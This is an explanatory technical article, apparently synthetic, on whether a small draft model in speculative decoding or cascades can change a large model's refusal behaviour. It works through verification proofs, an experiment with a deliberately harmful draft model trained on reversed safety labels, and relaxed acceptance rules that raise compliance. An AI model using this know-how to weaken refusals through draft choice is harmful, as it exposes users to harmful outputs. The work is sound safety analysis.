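# How a small model's drafts can change a large model's safety behaviour in cascaded generation

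## How a small and a large model share the work of generating text

Cascaded generation produces text with two language models of different sizes. A small model, which is cheap to run, writes first, and a rule decides which parts of its output a large model checks, replaces or takes over. In *PyroDash*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a small model on five sets of mathematics problems and called a large one for about one problem in eighty. The bill fell from $49.36 to $1.78, while average accuracy fell from 57.68 to 54.55 percent. In speculative decoding, the best-known variety of cascaded generation, the large model checks everything the small one drafts. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's AI Overviews among the products that use it, and the common serving programs vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang have it built in.

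Builders of these systems usually measure speed, price and accuracy. But developers also train large models to refuse harmful requests, and small models often refuse them much less reliably. When a small model writes most of the words, it is not obvious which model determines whether the system refuses.

### Next-token distributions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are its next-token distribution. To write, the software around the model draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

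p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so a different first word changes the probabilities for the rest of the reply.

Operators can adjust how tokens are sampled, usually by setting the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. At T = 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always chooses the most probable token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that all such settings amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. Below, p is the large model's next-token distribution and q is the small model's, both after adjustment.

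### Why checking costs less than writing

A model generates text one token at a time, because the pass that produces each token needs the previous token as input. For each token, the chip must also read all the model's weights from memory, which takes most of the time. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) report in *Only Accepted Tokens Count* that on the H100, a common data-centre chip, arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 316 operations per byte read. Generating text for a single user takes about 10, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

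Once the small model has proposed five tokens, the text before each one is known, so the large model can compute its distribution at all five positions in one pass, reading its weights only once. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the observation that scoring a short continuation takes about as long as sampling one token. The method made Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2 to 2.5 times faster. *Lossless but Not Free* (Chordiya, 2026) reports that a pass on a laptop took 35.2 milliseconds for one token and 42.3 milliseconds for five.

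How much drafting saves depends on the hardware, the software and the load. With different software on the same laptop, Chordiya found that checking five tokens took nearly as much work as writing four, because the program read the weights again for each position. When a chip serves many users at once, their requests already share each reading of the weights, and Ma and colleagues found that some drafting schemes then use more energy than they save. *Exstill* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so each extra token to check can require reading additional weights. Operators have a reason to check less when checking is expensive.

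### The hand-off designs

The gate is the rule that determines whether to keep the small model's output or call the large model, based on a number called the gating score. Passing work to the large model is called deferral. Designs differ in how much text each decision covers and in what input the gate uses.

The largest unit of work that the two models can divide between them is the whole query. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing, where a gate picks a model before either has written anything, from cascading in the narrow sense, where the small model answers first and the system escalates to the large model if the answer scores too low. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, study this kind of cascading, with scores computed from the probabilities the small model assigned to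 its own tokens. In both arrangements, one model writes the entire reply. If the system uses the small model's answer, the large model never processes the request.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the two models can divide the work by step, a middle-sized unit. In *GlimpRouter* (2026), the small model writes only the first token of each step, and the gate uses it to estimate how hard the step will be. *TrigReason* (2026) brings in the large model to plan at the start, and later when the small model's reasoning starts repeating itself or its confidence is extraordinarily high. Most confidence gates instead treat high confidence as a reason to let the small model continue.

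The gate may act on every token. Some systems instead hand over a longer stretch from a point chosen mid-reply. In *PyroDash*, the small model emits a special token, and the large model then finishes the answer. The large model in *RelayLLM* (2026) writes only a limited span before the small one resumes.

The information available to a gate depends on when the large model runs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, note that an ordinary cascade cannot use the large model's distribution, p, to decide whether to defer, because computing p requires the large-model run that the cascade is meant to avoid. Its gate has to use the small model's distribution, q, for instance its highest probability. If the large model instead scores every drafted block in parallel, p is available at each position and the gate can compare the two distributions.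 The remaining option is a separate scorer, such as a trained classifier.

| Unit | Gate reads the small model alone | Gate reads both models | Gate reads a separate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query | Gupta and colleagues: probabilities of the small model's own answer | Gupta and colleagues: the same, plus activations from the large model's middle layers | Moslem and Kelleher: a router that takes only the prompt |
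| Reasoning step | *GlimpRouter*: the first token of the step | The large model rates each step, the constant polling that *TrigReason* replaces | *RelayLLM*: judges or verifiers that validate the small model's output |
| Token | Narasimhan and colleagues: the highest probability in q | Leviathan and colleagues: a test that compares p and q on each drafted token | Lyu and colleagues: a small trained network that picks a model per token, in the earlier system CITER |

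The gates in the left-hand column are risky because they read only the small model. Without a measurement of what the large model would have written, they can't directly detect when the two disagree.

### The output distribution and drift

One formula covers most of these gates. Narasimhan and colleagues write the distribution from which the whole system in effect samples as

π(x) = (1 − δ) · q(x) + δ · p(x)

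where x is a possible next token and δ is the deferral decision: 0 if the gate keeps the small model, 1 if it defers. Gupta and colleagues use the same form for whole queries, with p and q as distributions over complete replies. The share of cases with δ = 1 is the deferral rate. In *PyroDash* δ can switch from 0 to 1 once per reply and then stays there.

The original form of speculative decoding uses exact verification, which is designed to make π equal p at every position, as though δ were always 1, even when the small model drafted most of the tokens. Relaxed verification accepts more of the draft to increase speed. This lets π differ from p, sometimes in ways that a δ of 0 or 1 cannot describe, but π still means the distribution the system actually samples from.

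Drift is the difference between π and p, that is, between the system and the large model running alone. The standard measure is total variation distance, or TV:

TV(π, p) = ½ Σ |π(x) − p(x)|

with the sum running over all tokens. TV lies between 0 and 1, and it is the most by which the two distributions can differ on the probability of any event. If TV is 0.05 at the start of a reply, the chance that the first token opens a refusal can have moved by at most five percentage points.

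For a gate of the δ kind, subtracting p from both sides of the formula for π gives π − p = (1 − δ)(q − p), so TV(π, p) = (1 − δ) · TV(q, p). Drift at a given position is then either zero or the full distance between the two models, which can make average drift misleading. A system that defers on nearly all hard mathematics but never on harmful requests answers every harmful request as the small model would, yet it can have low average drift because harmful requests are a small part of ordinary traffic.

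The reply as a whole can drift even if drift is zero at one position. Suppose the small model has already written "Sure, here is how" when the gate defers to the large model. The large model then samples from p given those words, and may be far less likely to refuse than at the start of the reply.

### Refusal as a probability

Here, the large model's "preferences" are the probabilities it assigns after safety training, including its probability of refusing. The term does not imply wishes or intentions.

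Whether a model refuses a prompt is a matter of probability. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts did not always get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Some of that variation is noise from hardware and from the model that graded the replies, since a few verdicts changed even under greedy decoding. Temperature also matters. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled again at T = 2.0, and on average 91.9 percent of the refusals remained. A system that faithfully reproduces the large model's behaviour will therefore fail to refuse harmful prompts as often as the large model does.

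A small invented example will serve throughout. A user sends a harmful request, and the first token of the reply either opens a refusal or begins to comply:

| First token | Large model (p) | Small model (q) |
|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| "comply" | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The total variation distance between the models is TV(q, p) = ½(|0.30 − 0.90| + |0.70 − 0.10|) = 0.60. If a gate defers to the large model on half of such requests, the system opens with a refusal 60 percent of the time, halfway between the two models' refusal rates.

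Sampling settings considerably change the models' refusal probabilities and the TV between them. Raising the temperature from the table's T = 1 to T = 2 lowers the large model's refusal probability to 0.75 and raises the small model's to about 0.40, which shrinks TV to about 0.35. Under greedy decoding, the large model always refuses and the small one always complies, so TV is 1.

The gap in the example is, if anything, modest. On 200 adversarial prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks failed 89.5 percent of the time against Qwen3-8B and 19.5 percent of the time against the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, the figures were 91.5 and 10.5 percent. These rates are based on complete replies generated with greedy decoding, so they correspond only loosely to first-token probabilities.

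Treating a single token as the whole decision to refuse is a simplification, but a reasonable one for ordinary chat models. Howard and colleagues rely on a few tokens typically being enough to tell whether a model is refusing. The simplification fits reasoning models less well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated several chains of reasoning per prompt and several replies per chain, and found that fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in refusals in all four models tested. Part of the decision happens in the reasoning, before the reply begins, and in a step-level system the small model may have written much of that reasoning.

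### Two opposed expectations

One view is that the small model cannot affect safety because the large model checks its drafts. Leviathan and colleagues prove that their method leaves the output distribution unchanged for any choice of small model. A small model that had lost all its safety training would then slow the system down, because the check would reject more of its drafts, but it would do no other harm. In the example, the system refuses with probability 0.90.

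The opposite view is that the system is only as safe as its least safe part. Zhang and colleagues argue that a relaxed check can accept tokens the large model would have rejected, and that one such token early in a reply can turn a refusal into compliance. When a whole-query gate keeps the small model's answer, the large model doesn't check it at all. On this view, the example system refuses with probability 0.30.

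## Why exact verification keeps the large model's behaviour

Exact verification relies on speculative sampling, which Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. developed independently. Chen et al. write p for the small model and q for the large one, the reverse of the notation used below.

### One round of speculative sampling

A round has four steps:

1. The small model drafts k tokens one after another, sampling each from q. The software keeps q for every position.
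2. The large model reads the whole draft in a single pass, which gives p at each of the k positions and at the position after the last one.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything drafted after it, and draws a replacement from p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(z) − q(z)), where the sum runs over all tokens z. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from p at the final position.

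The next round starts from the lengthened text, so each pass of the large model adds between 1 and k + 1 tokens.

A token always passes the check if q gives it no more probability than p does. A token that the small model proposes too often passes only some of the time. The replacement step adds the missing probability to tokens that the small model proposes too rarely, because p′ is positive only where p exceeds q.

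### The proof

Take one position and hold the text before it fixed. A token y can reach the output by surviving the check or by coming in as a replacement. The probability that the small model drafts y and the software accepts it is

q(y) · min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y))

Summing this over all tokens gives the acceptance rate. Since min(p, q) = ½(p + q − |p − q|), and p and q each sum to 1,

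Σ min(p(y), q(y)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)| = 1 − TV(p, q)

The software therefore rejects with probability TV(p, q). This is also equal to Σ max(0, p(z) − q(z)), the denominator of p′, so the denominator cancels when the rejection probability multiplies p′(y). What remains is max(0, p(y) − q(y)), the probability that y comes in as a replacement. Adding the two routes gives

min(p(y), q(y)) + max(0, p(y) − q(y)) = p(y)

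In the running example, the small model drafts "comply" 70 percent of the time, and the draft survives with probability 0.10/0.70, or one in seven:

| First token | Drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "comply" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The acceptance rate is 0.40, which is 1 minus the total variation distance of 0.60.

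The proof doesn't require q to come from a good model. Suppose someone retrains the small model until it drafts "comply" 99 percent of the time. The software then accepts "comply" with probability 0.10/0.99, so the system still outputs it with probability 0.10. Generation only gets slower, because rejections rise from 60 to 89 percent. Leviathan and colleagues drafted English-to-German translations with a bigram model, which is just a table of which token tends to follow which. The large model accepted about a fifth of the drafted tokens, enough for an estimated speed-up of 1.25 times. The guarantee also means a small model that refuses every harmful request can't raise the system's refusal rate above 0.90.

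The argument extends to whole replies, because at every position the next token follows p given the text already accepted. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, prove that every output sequence has the same probability as under the large model alone. Drafting therefore doesn't make a bad opening, or the drift it can cause, any more likely. The small model may draft "Sure, here is how", but those words stay in the reply only as often as the large model would have written them.

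Yin and colleagues also show that the expected number of rejections in a reply is the sum of TV(p, q) over its positions, averaged over text that the large model would write. A small model that differs from the large one only at the opening token therefore adds less than one rejection per reply, which barely affects overall speed. They also prove that no rule that checks a single draft by accepting or rejecting its tokens can reject fewer tokens on average and still reproduce p exactly. Relaxed verification exists because an operator who wants more acceptances from the same two models and the same single draft has to let π move away from p.

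### What the guarantee means in practice

The rule is simpler at temperature zero. The software accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's most probable token, and otherwise replaces it with the most probable one (Sharma, 2026, *When Is a Draft Accepted?*). The system should then produce exactly the text that the large model would produce alone, so a tester can compare the two outputs. At higher temperatures, two runs of the large model differ from each other, so a tester has to compare distributions over many samples.

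Chordiya made such a comparison at T = 1, with about 9,200 tokens from a speculative system and as many from its large model alone. A chi-squared test on the token frequencies found no detectable difference (p = 0.976). This is good evidence that the sampling code worked but weak evidence about refusals, because the 100 prompts were ordinary requests for things like explanations, summaries and code, and pooled token counts would hide a change confined to a few prompts. Chen and colleagues instead compared benchmark scores, and found that Chinchilla scored about the same on summarisation and programming tasks with and without drafting.

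### A test with a deliberately harmful draft

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, looked at safety directly. The question was whether a small model's safety training, or its absence, could leak through the check in a real serving program, vLLM version 0.19. The main experiment used three pairs of models:

- Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, drafted for by the 1-billion version
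- Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, drafted for by the 1.5-billion version
- Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, drafted for by the 0.5-billion version

Each pair answered 953 prompts. They included 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, 120 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's refusals), 198 questions that test for social bias and 50 that test for common falsehoods. The other 485 were general-knowledge and science questions, which served as a control. Pattern-matching programs scored the answers, and a separate language model also scored those from the main experiment.

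Kadadekar's screen compares the speculative system with the large model alone on the same prompts, using three criteria:

- **Effect size.** For each task, the software computes Cohen's h = |2 arcsin √r₁ − 2 arcsin √r₂|, where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rates of safe answers. This must stay below 0.1. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent: an h of 0.1 is about five percentage points when the rate is 50 percent, four when it is 80 percent and three when it is 90 percent.
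- **Equivalence.** A pair of one-sided statistical tests must rule out a difference of three points or more in either direction.
- **Byte identity.** If at least 99.5 percent of outputs are identical byte for byte, the system earns a "strong" pass. With fewer identical outputs it can still earn a "moderate" one, provided it meets the other two criteria.

For the hardest test, Kadadekar made a harmful draft model by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on 12,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Kadadekar reversed the labels, so training favoured the reply originally marked as worse. On its own, this model refused 2 percent of AdvBench prompts, while the normal draft model refused 93 percent. When the harmful model drafted for the unmodified 3-billion-parameter Llama, all 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the normal draft model. A draft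 model compressed to 4 bits per weight also gave the same outputs.

The system refused 79 percent of the AdvBench prompts with either draft, exactly the large model's own rate. On these figures, the normal draft model refuses more often than the large model, so the check removed its extra caution as well as the harmful model's compliance. The 4,006 outputs come from only 953 prompts, each run under two settings of the check, with 420 of them repeated at five draft lengths. The outputs would also be identical if the server had loaded the wrong draft model. The acceptance rates logged for every request can distinguish the two cases, because the large model should reject the harmful draft far more often on harmful prompts.

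Kadadekar separately compared the speculative system with the large model running alone. Of 2,859 outputs, 2,592 (90.66 percent) were identical. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. The safety verdict changed in ten of these, which is 0.35 percent of all comparisons, or about 0.7 percent of those on safety prompts. Refusal rates on AdvBench were the same with and without drafting for all three pairs, at 79, 97 and 98 percent.

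The largest effect on AdvBench refusals was an h of 0.024, or one prompt in a hundred, and it occurred when Kadadekar switched the Llama pair between two 16-bit number formats, from fp16 to bf16. The same switch produced the largest effect on any safety task, an h of 0.054, when one Qwen pair's score on jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8 to 43.5 percent. Both effects therefore reflect the number format more than the draft. In the detailed results, only 36 to 53 percent of outputs matched the earlier ones after the switch, but the abstract gives that range as the share that changed.

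The statistical evidence is weaker than the byte comparisons. Kadadekar counts the 2.7-point shift on jailbreak prompts as equivalent within three points, but 120 prompts are too few to show that the true shift is under three. Within a single condition, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points. Kadadekar also set the 0.1 cutoff after seeing the results, but acknowledges that this is circular and recommends 0.2 until someone calibrates the screen on independent data. The observed effects are well below both cutoffs.

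The scope is also narrow, because every comparison used temperature zero, one serving program and a large model of at most 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar did run a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter draft model, and it refused 83.9 percent of 700 AdvBench requests. But the 70-billion model was not run alone, so the figure can't be used to tell whether drafting changed anything. The confidence interval of 80.9 to 86.4 percent is also too narrow, because the 700 requests are 100 prompts repeated under seven settings.

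### Why the "typical acceptance" result says little about higher temperatures

Kadadekar tested two settings of the check and labelled one "typical acceptance". In the literature, that name refers to a relaxed rule from a system called Medusa. Sharma describes the rule as accepting high-probability tokens even when they are not the large model's most likely ones, with a threshold that depends on how spread out p is. Kadadekar found no significant difference in safety under the setting labelled "typical acceptance". The verdict changed on two to four of the 953 prompts for each pair.

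Relaxing the acceptance rule changes almost nothing at temperature zero, because the adjusted p puts all its probability on one token. Every other token has probability 0 and fails. At T = 1, however, a rule that accepted every token with a p of at least 0.05 would accept "comply" each time the small model drafted it, and the example system would comply 70 percent of the time.

The label is also doubtful. Kadadekar's configuration selected vLLM's "probabilistic" option, which is supposed to apply the ordinary p/q test, according to *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection* (bedeks, 2026), a proposed correction to vLLM's code. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* lists the available settings as "strict", "probabilistic" and "synthetic", and does not include typical acceptance. The experiment therefore probably compared two forms of exact verification. Its null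 result fits the theorem, but it is not evidence that relaxed verification is safe.

### Rounding

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Real hardware stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A pass over five positions can group the additions differently from a pass over one, which shifts the computed p. Even without drafting, Chordiya measured shifts on a laptop of up to about 0.1 in the logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. Such a shift changes a greedy choice only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied. But Chen and colleagues warn that a single changed token can substantially change the text that follows.

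The share of outputs that stay identical varies widely. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports 90 to 96 percent. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, found exact matches for 45 percent of 1,190 prompts with a model that drafts for itself. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), checking four tokens at a time left 40 percent of 128-token outputs from a small Qwen model identical. All three studies used bf16, which keeps fewer digits than the fp16 used in Kadadekar's main runs.

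*Vega-Fafnir* traces this noise to the shape of the pass (how many positions the model processes at once) and to the stored intermediate results that wide passes leave behind. Padding the input changed 68 percent of outputs. When drafted and plain decoding used passes of one fixed shape, both gave identical outputs on all 100 test prompts. This probably explains why Kadadekar's drafts agreed perfectly with one another but not with the large model alone, since every checking pass at a given draft length has the same width, whichever model wrote the draft.

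Rounding of this kind gives the small model's preferences very little influence. *SpecPilot* (2026) reports that where a standard speculative system's output first diverged from plain decoding, the log-probabilities of the two competing tokens differed by at most 0.232, so one token was at most about 1.26 times as probable as the other. In the running example, "refuse" is nine times as probable as "comply", far outside that range. When the large model is almost evenly split between refusing and complying, rounding could flip the outcome in either direction.

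Checking drafts with a compressed copy of the large model is a more serious departure from exact verification. *SpecPilot* warns that a low-precision checking pass can change tokens even when there is no near-tie. The system then reproduces the compressed copy's distribution, including any damage compression did to its refusals.

### Mismatched settings and bugs

The check must use the same q that the small model sampled from. Suppose the small model drafts greedily, so that it always proposes "comply", but the check uses its T = 1 probability of 0.70. The check then accepts "comply" one time in seven, so the system complies 14.3 percent of the time instead of 10. An error in the large model's distribution p also carries over to the output. If the software computes p at T = 2 when the operator intended T = 1, the system refuses 75 percent of the time instead of 90.

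Kadadekar's experiment could not have caught an error in q, because greedy verification compares only the top tokens and never uses q's probabilities. One such error occurred in vLLM, which failed to pass the small model's probabilities to the check, so the check used a fallback. With bedeks's correction, the acceptance rate for one pair of Qwen models rose from about 0.22 to 0.45. A missing q is less dangerous than a wrong one, because the check can treat each drafted token as if the small model had been certain of it, accept it with probability p(x), and otherwise draw from the remaining tokens in proportion to p. This again gives exactly p, with more rejections.

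The two models must also share a vocabulary, or the same token number will stand for different pieces of text. Chordiya notes that TinyLlama, with 32,000 tokens, cannot draft for Llama 3.1, which has 128,256. He also describes a classic mistake in which the software compares a drafted token with the large model's distribution for the neighbouring position. When the software serves several users at once, each user's draft may have a different number of accepted tokens, so positions and stored results have to be realigned after every round. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found two existing implementations whose greedy outputs did not match the large model's. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (2026) attributes corrupted outputs of this kind to misaligned positions, masks and caches. It also points to three reinforcement learning systems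 whose developers call their acceleration lossless without comparing the finished system's output distribution with drafting on and off.

These faults are hard to test for. According to *SpecPilot*, requiring identical outputs rejects correct systems because of rounding, while measuring accuracy on benchmark tasks misses faulty ones. It instead checks every token statistically against a standard system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses the theorem as a control. Exact verification should leave quality unchanged, so any measured change beyond the normal variation between samples indicates a fault in the code. This control exposed two defects during development.

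When replies are sampled above temperature zero, the main obstacle to testing refusals is sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in compliance from 10 to 14.3 percent in the example above, a tester would need about 900 replies to that prompt from the speculative system and another 900 from the large model alone.

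## How relaxed verification moves the output away from the large model

### Why operators relax the check

Exact verification saves little time when the two models often disagree, because it rejects more of the draft. Holsman, Huang and Dhingra (2025), in *Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff*, argue that the exact test often rejects tokens that would not have harmed the quality of the answer. Relaxed verification, usually called lossy speculative decoding, accepts some of these tokens.

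The extra speed has a minimum price. Suppose a relaxed system samples from some distribution π. As *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) explains, the distance from π to q determines how many drafted tokens the system accepts, and the distance from π to p is its drift. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

TV(π, q) + TV(π, p) ≥ TV(q, p)

The first term is the lowest rejection rate at which a system can turn drafts from q into samples from π. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.60. Exact verification has no drift and rejects 60 percent of drafts, so a system that rejects only 40 percent must drift by at least 0.20. *DIVERSED* (2026) also concludes, from a theorem by Yin and colleagues, that fewer rejections necessarily mean more bias. The rules below differ mainly in which parts of the output they change. A rule that replaces "big" with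 "large" can have the same average drift as one that replaces a refusal with an answer.

Nearly all the experiments on relaxed verification measure task quality, such as the share of mathematics problems solved, so every refusal figure below for the running example is inferred from the formulas. Zhang and colleagues, however, tested six relaxed methods against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes) and report an asymmetry between security and utility. Their scale runs from 0, the small model's performance, to 1, the large model's. In the running example, a system that refused 80 percent of the time would score (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.83.

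### The lenient ratio test

Narasimhan and colleagues give a general method for finding the distribution a relaxed system samples from. In both the acceptance test and the replacement step of exact verification, they replace p with any distribution π that the software can compute from q and p. The proof still works, so the system samples exactly from π.

The simplest relaxation makes the ratio test more lenient. The software accepts x with probability

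min(1, p(x) / ((1 − α) · q(x)))

where α is 0 for exact verification and approaches 1 as the test loosens. It draws replacements in proportion to max(0, p(x)/β − q(x)), where β is a second setting, no smaller than 1 − α. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this corresponds to

π(x) = max{ min{ q(x), p(x)/(1 − α) }, p(x)/β }

with β chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Neither term inside the outer maximum can exceed p(x)/(1 − α), so no token can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as probable as it is under the large model.

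Many implementations set β to 1. The bound still holds, because a token that the small model proposes too often ends up with probability min{q(x), p(x)/(1 − α)}, and replacements raise the probability of any other token to at most p(x).

With α = 0.5 in the running example, the small model drafts "comply" 70 percent of the time, and that draft now passes with probability 0.10/(0.5 × 0.70), or 2/7. The system therefore complies 20 percent of the time instead of 10. The rejection rate falls from 60 to 50 percent, and all the additional accepted drafts are "comply".

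The bound does not depend on q. If someone retrains the small model to draft "comply" 99 percent of the time, the system still complies only 20 percent of the time. The bound is also proportional to p, so it is tightest for requests the large model almost always refuses. If the large model complies with a request once in a thousand attempts, the relaxed system complies at most twice in a thousand. But if the large model complies 40 percent of the time, the bound is 80 percent, and the system complies 70 percent of the time, as often as the small model. Larsen's experiments suggest that large models commonly comply with a request on some attempts and refuse it on others.

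Some forms of lenience set no fixed limit on how much a token's probability can rise. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (July 2026), which compares many relaxed rules, writes 1 − α as a lenience factor ℓ. It notes that the DistillSpec system also tried replacing p/ℓ with p/ℓ² or with p raised to the power ℓ. With the power form and ℓ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.0001 under the large model can rise to 0.01, a hundredfold increase. An operator therefore needs to know which formula a system uses as well as its value of ℓ.

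The bound loosens over a sequence because the per-token factors multiply. A particular reply of n tokens can become up to 1/(1 − α)ⁿ times as probable as under the large model. With α = 0.1, the factor is 1.11 for one token but about 194 for 50 tokens. A harmful 50-token reply that the large model would write once in 10,000 attempts could appear as often as about once in 50.

The full factor is a worst case, reached only if the small model over-proposes all 50 tokens in the reply by at least 11 percent. In ordinary text, the two models roughly agree at most positions. If the first three tokens determine whether the system refuses, the relevant factor is 1.37.

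### Speculative cascades

Narasimhan and colleagues use the same general method to build speculative cascades. At each position, a deferral rule selects either q or p as the distribution to sample from. In an ordinary cascade, Chow's rule defers to the large model if the small model's highest probability is too low. The rule in a speculative cascade can also use p.

The aim is different from that of exact verification. The rules try to minimise errors against the ground truth, meaning the distribution of correct text, and not against p. Since the software has no access to the ground truth, it uses each model's highest probability as an estimate of how likely that model is to be right. Two of the rules compare these estimates directly:

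- Diff defers when max q < max p − α.
- OPT defers when max q < max p − α · TV(p, q).

OPT includes the distance between the models because disagreement causes rejections, which take time. The large model therefore needs a bigger lead to take over where the two models disagree more. This helps save time, but an operator trying to preserve the large model's refusals would want it to take over more easily in those places.

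In the running example, the small model's highest probability is 0.70 and the large model's is 0.90, so the large model leads by 0.20. With α = 0.1, Diff defers to the large model, so the system complies 10 percent of the time. With α = 0.3, it keeps the small model, so the system complies 70 percent of the time. OPT with α = 0.5 also keeps the small model, because it requires a lead of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to defer.

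A confidently wrong small model is worse. If it drafts "comply" 99 percent of the time, its highest probability exceeds the large model's 0.90, so neither rule defers at any α, even zero, and the system complies 99 percent of the time. Both rules compare only how peaked the distributions are, and a distribution can be just as peaked on "comply" as on "refuse". Narasimhan and colleagues recognise the general problem that a poor token can pass because q happens to be more peaked than p.

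Their remedy is a token-specific rule, which judges the drafted token by its probability under p. The rule first forms a set of acceptable tokens, Top, containing every token whose p is at least (1 − α) times the highest p. It keeps a drafted token in this set and otherwise draws a new token from p:

π(x) = q(x) · 1[x ∈ Top] + p(x) · Σ q(v)

Here 1[x ∈ Top] is 1 if x is in the set and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the tokens outside the set. With α = 0.5 in the running example, a token needs a p of at least 0.45 to be in the set, so "refuse" is in it and "comply" is not. The small model drafts "comply" 70 percent of the time, and the fresh draw from p then yields "comply" one time in ten. The system therefore complies with probability 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the large model alone. The output still drifts from the large model's distribution, but towards that model's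 most probable token. The same effect would increase refusals of a harmless request that the large model already tends to refuse.

The protection comes from using p to judge the token. Narasimhan and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps a token when its probability under q is at least max p − α. With α = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.40. The variant keeps "comply", which has probability 0.70 under q, but rejects "refuse", which has 0.30, and replaces it with a fresh draw from p. The system then complies 73 percent of the time, more often than either model alone.

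Even the better rule can fail to preserve the large model's behaviour when that model's probability is split between two tokens. If p is 0.60 for "refuse" and 0.40 for "comply", both tokens are in the acceptable set at α = 0.5. The system then keeps whichever token the small model drafts, so it complies 70 percent of the time, the same rate as the small model.

### Thresholds, mixtures and judges

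*Revisiting Lossy Verification* sorts relaxed rules into two families, truncation-based and collaborative. Truncation is a common sampling setting that removes a model's least probable tokens before one is drawn. A truncation-based rule accepts any drafted token that would survive truncation in p, so how often a surviving token appears depends on q.

The token-specific cascade belongs to this family. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* describes its output as q restricted to the acceptable set and rescaled, which would reduce the probability of "comply" to zero in the running example. Narasimhan and colleagues' formula redistributes the rejected probability according to p instead, which is why "comply" has a probability of 0.07.

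Typical acceptance, the rule from Medusa, is also truncation-based. It accepts x when

p(x) ≥ min(ε, δ′ · e^(−H(p)))

where ε and δ′ are settings and H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The threshold falls when the large model has many plausible continuations. Sharma shows that this rule and several others reject a token solely because its probability under the large model is too low. A token just above the threshold passes every time, however heavily the small model favours it. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* tested values of ε from 0.05 to 0.25. In the running example, "comply" passes at 0.05 and fails at 0.25.

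Collaborative rules blend p and q. The lenient ratio test is one such rule, because it keeps q up to a ceiling. Another is interpolation, which samples from λp + (1 − λ)q. CoS fixes the weight λ in advance, while DIVERSED predicts it at each position from the internal states of both models. With equal weights, the example system complies 40 percent of the time.

Other collaborative systems train a judge, a small network that decides whether to keep a token the exact test would reject. In the example, "comply" has probability 0.70 if the judge approves it and 0.10 if not. One such judge, AutoJudge, learns from cases where the two models chose different tokens. The training procedure substitutes the small model's token, lets the large model finish, and labels the difference unimportant if the final answer stays correct. A refusal has no final answer to check this way, so the training doesn't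 directly teach the judge which tokens matter to refusing.

Fuzzy Speculative Decoding, the method of Holsman and colleagues, measures the divergence between p and q at each position. It keeps the small model's token if the divergence is below a threshold and otherwise samples from p. The drafted token's own probability does not affect this decision. Holsman and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 in bits. They suggest starting thresholds of 0.3 for a pair of Llama models, 0.4 for Qwen and 0.7 for Gemma.

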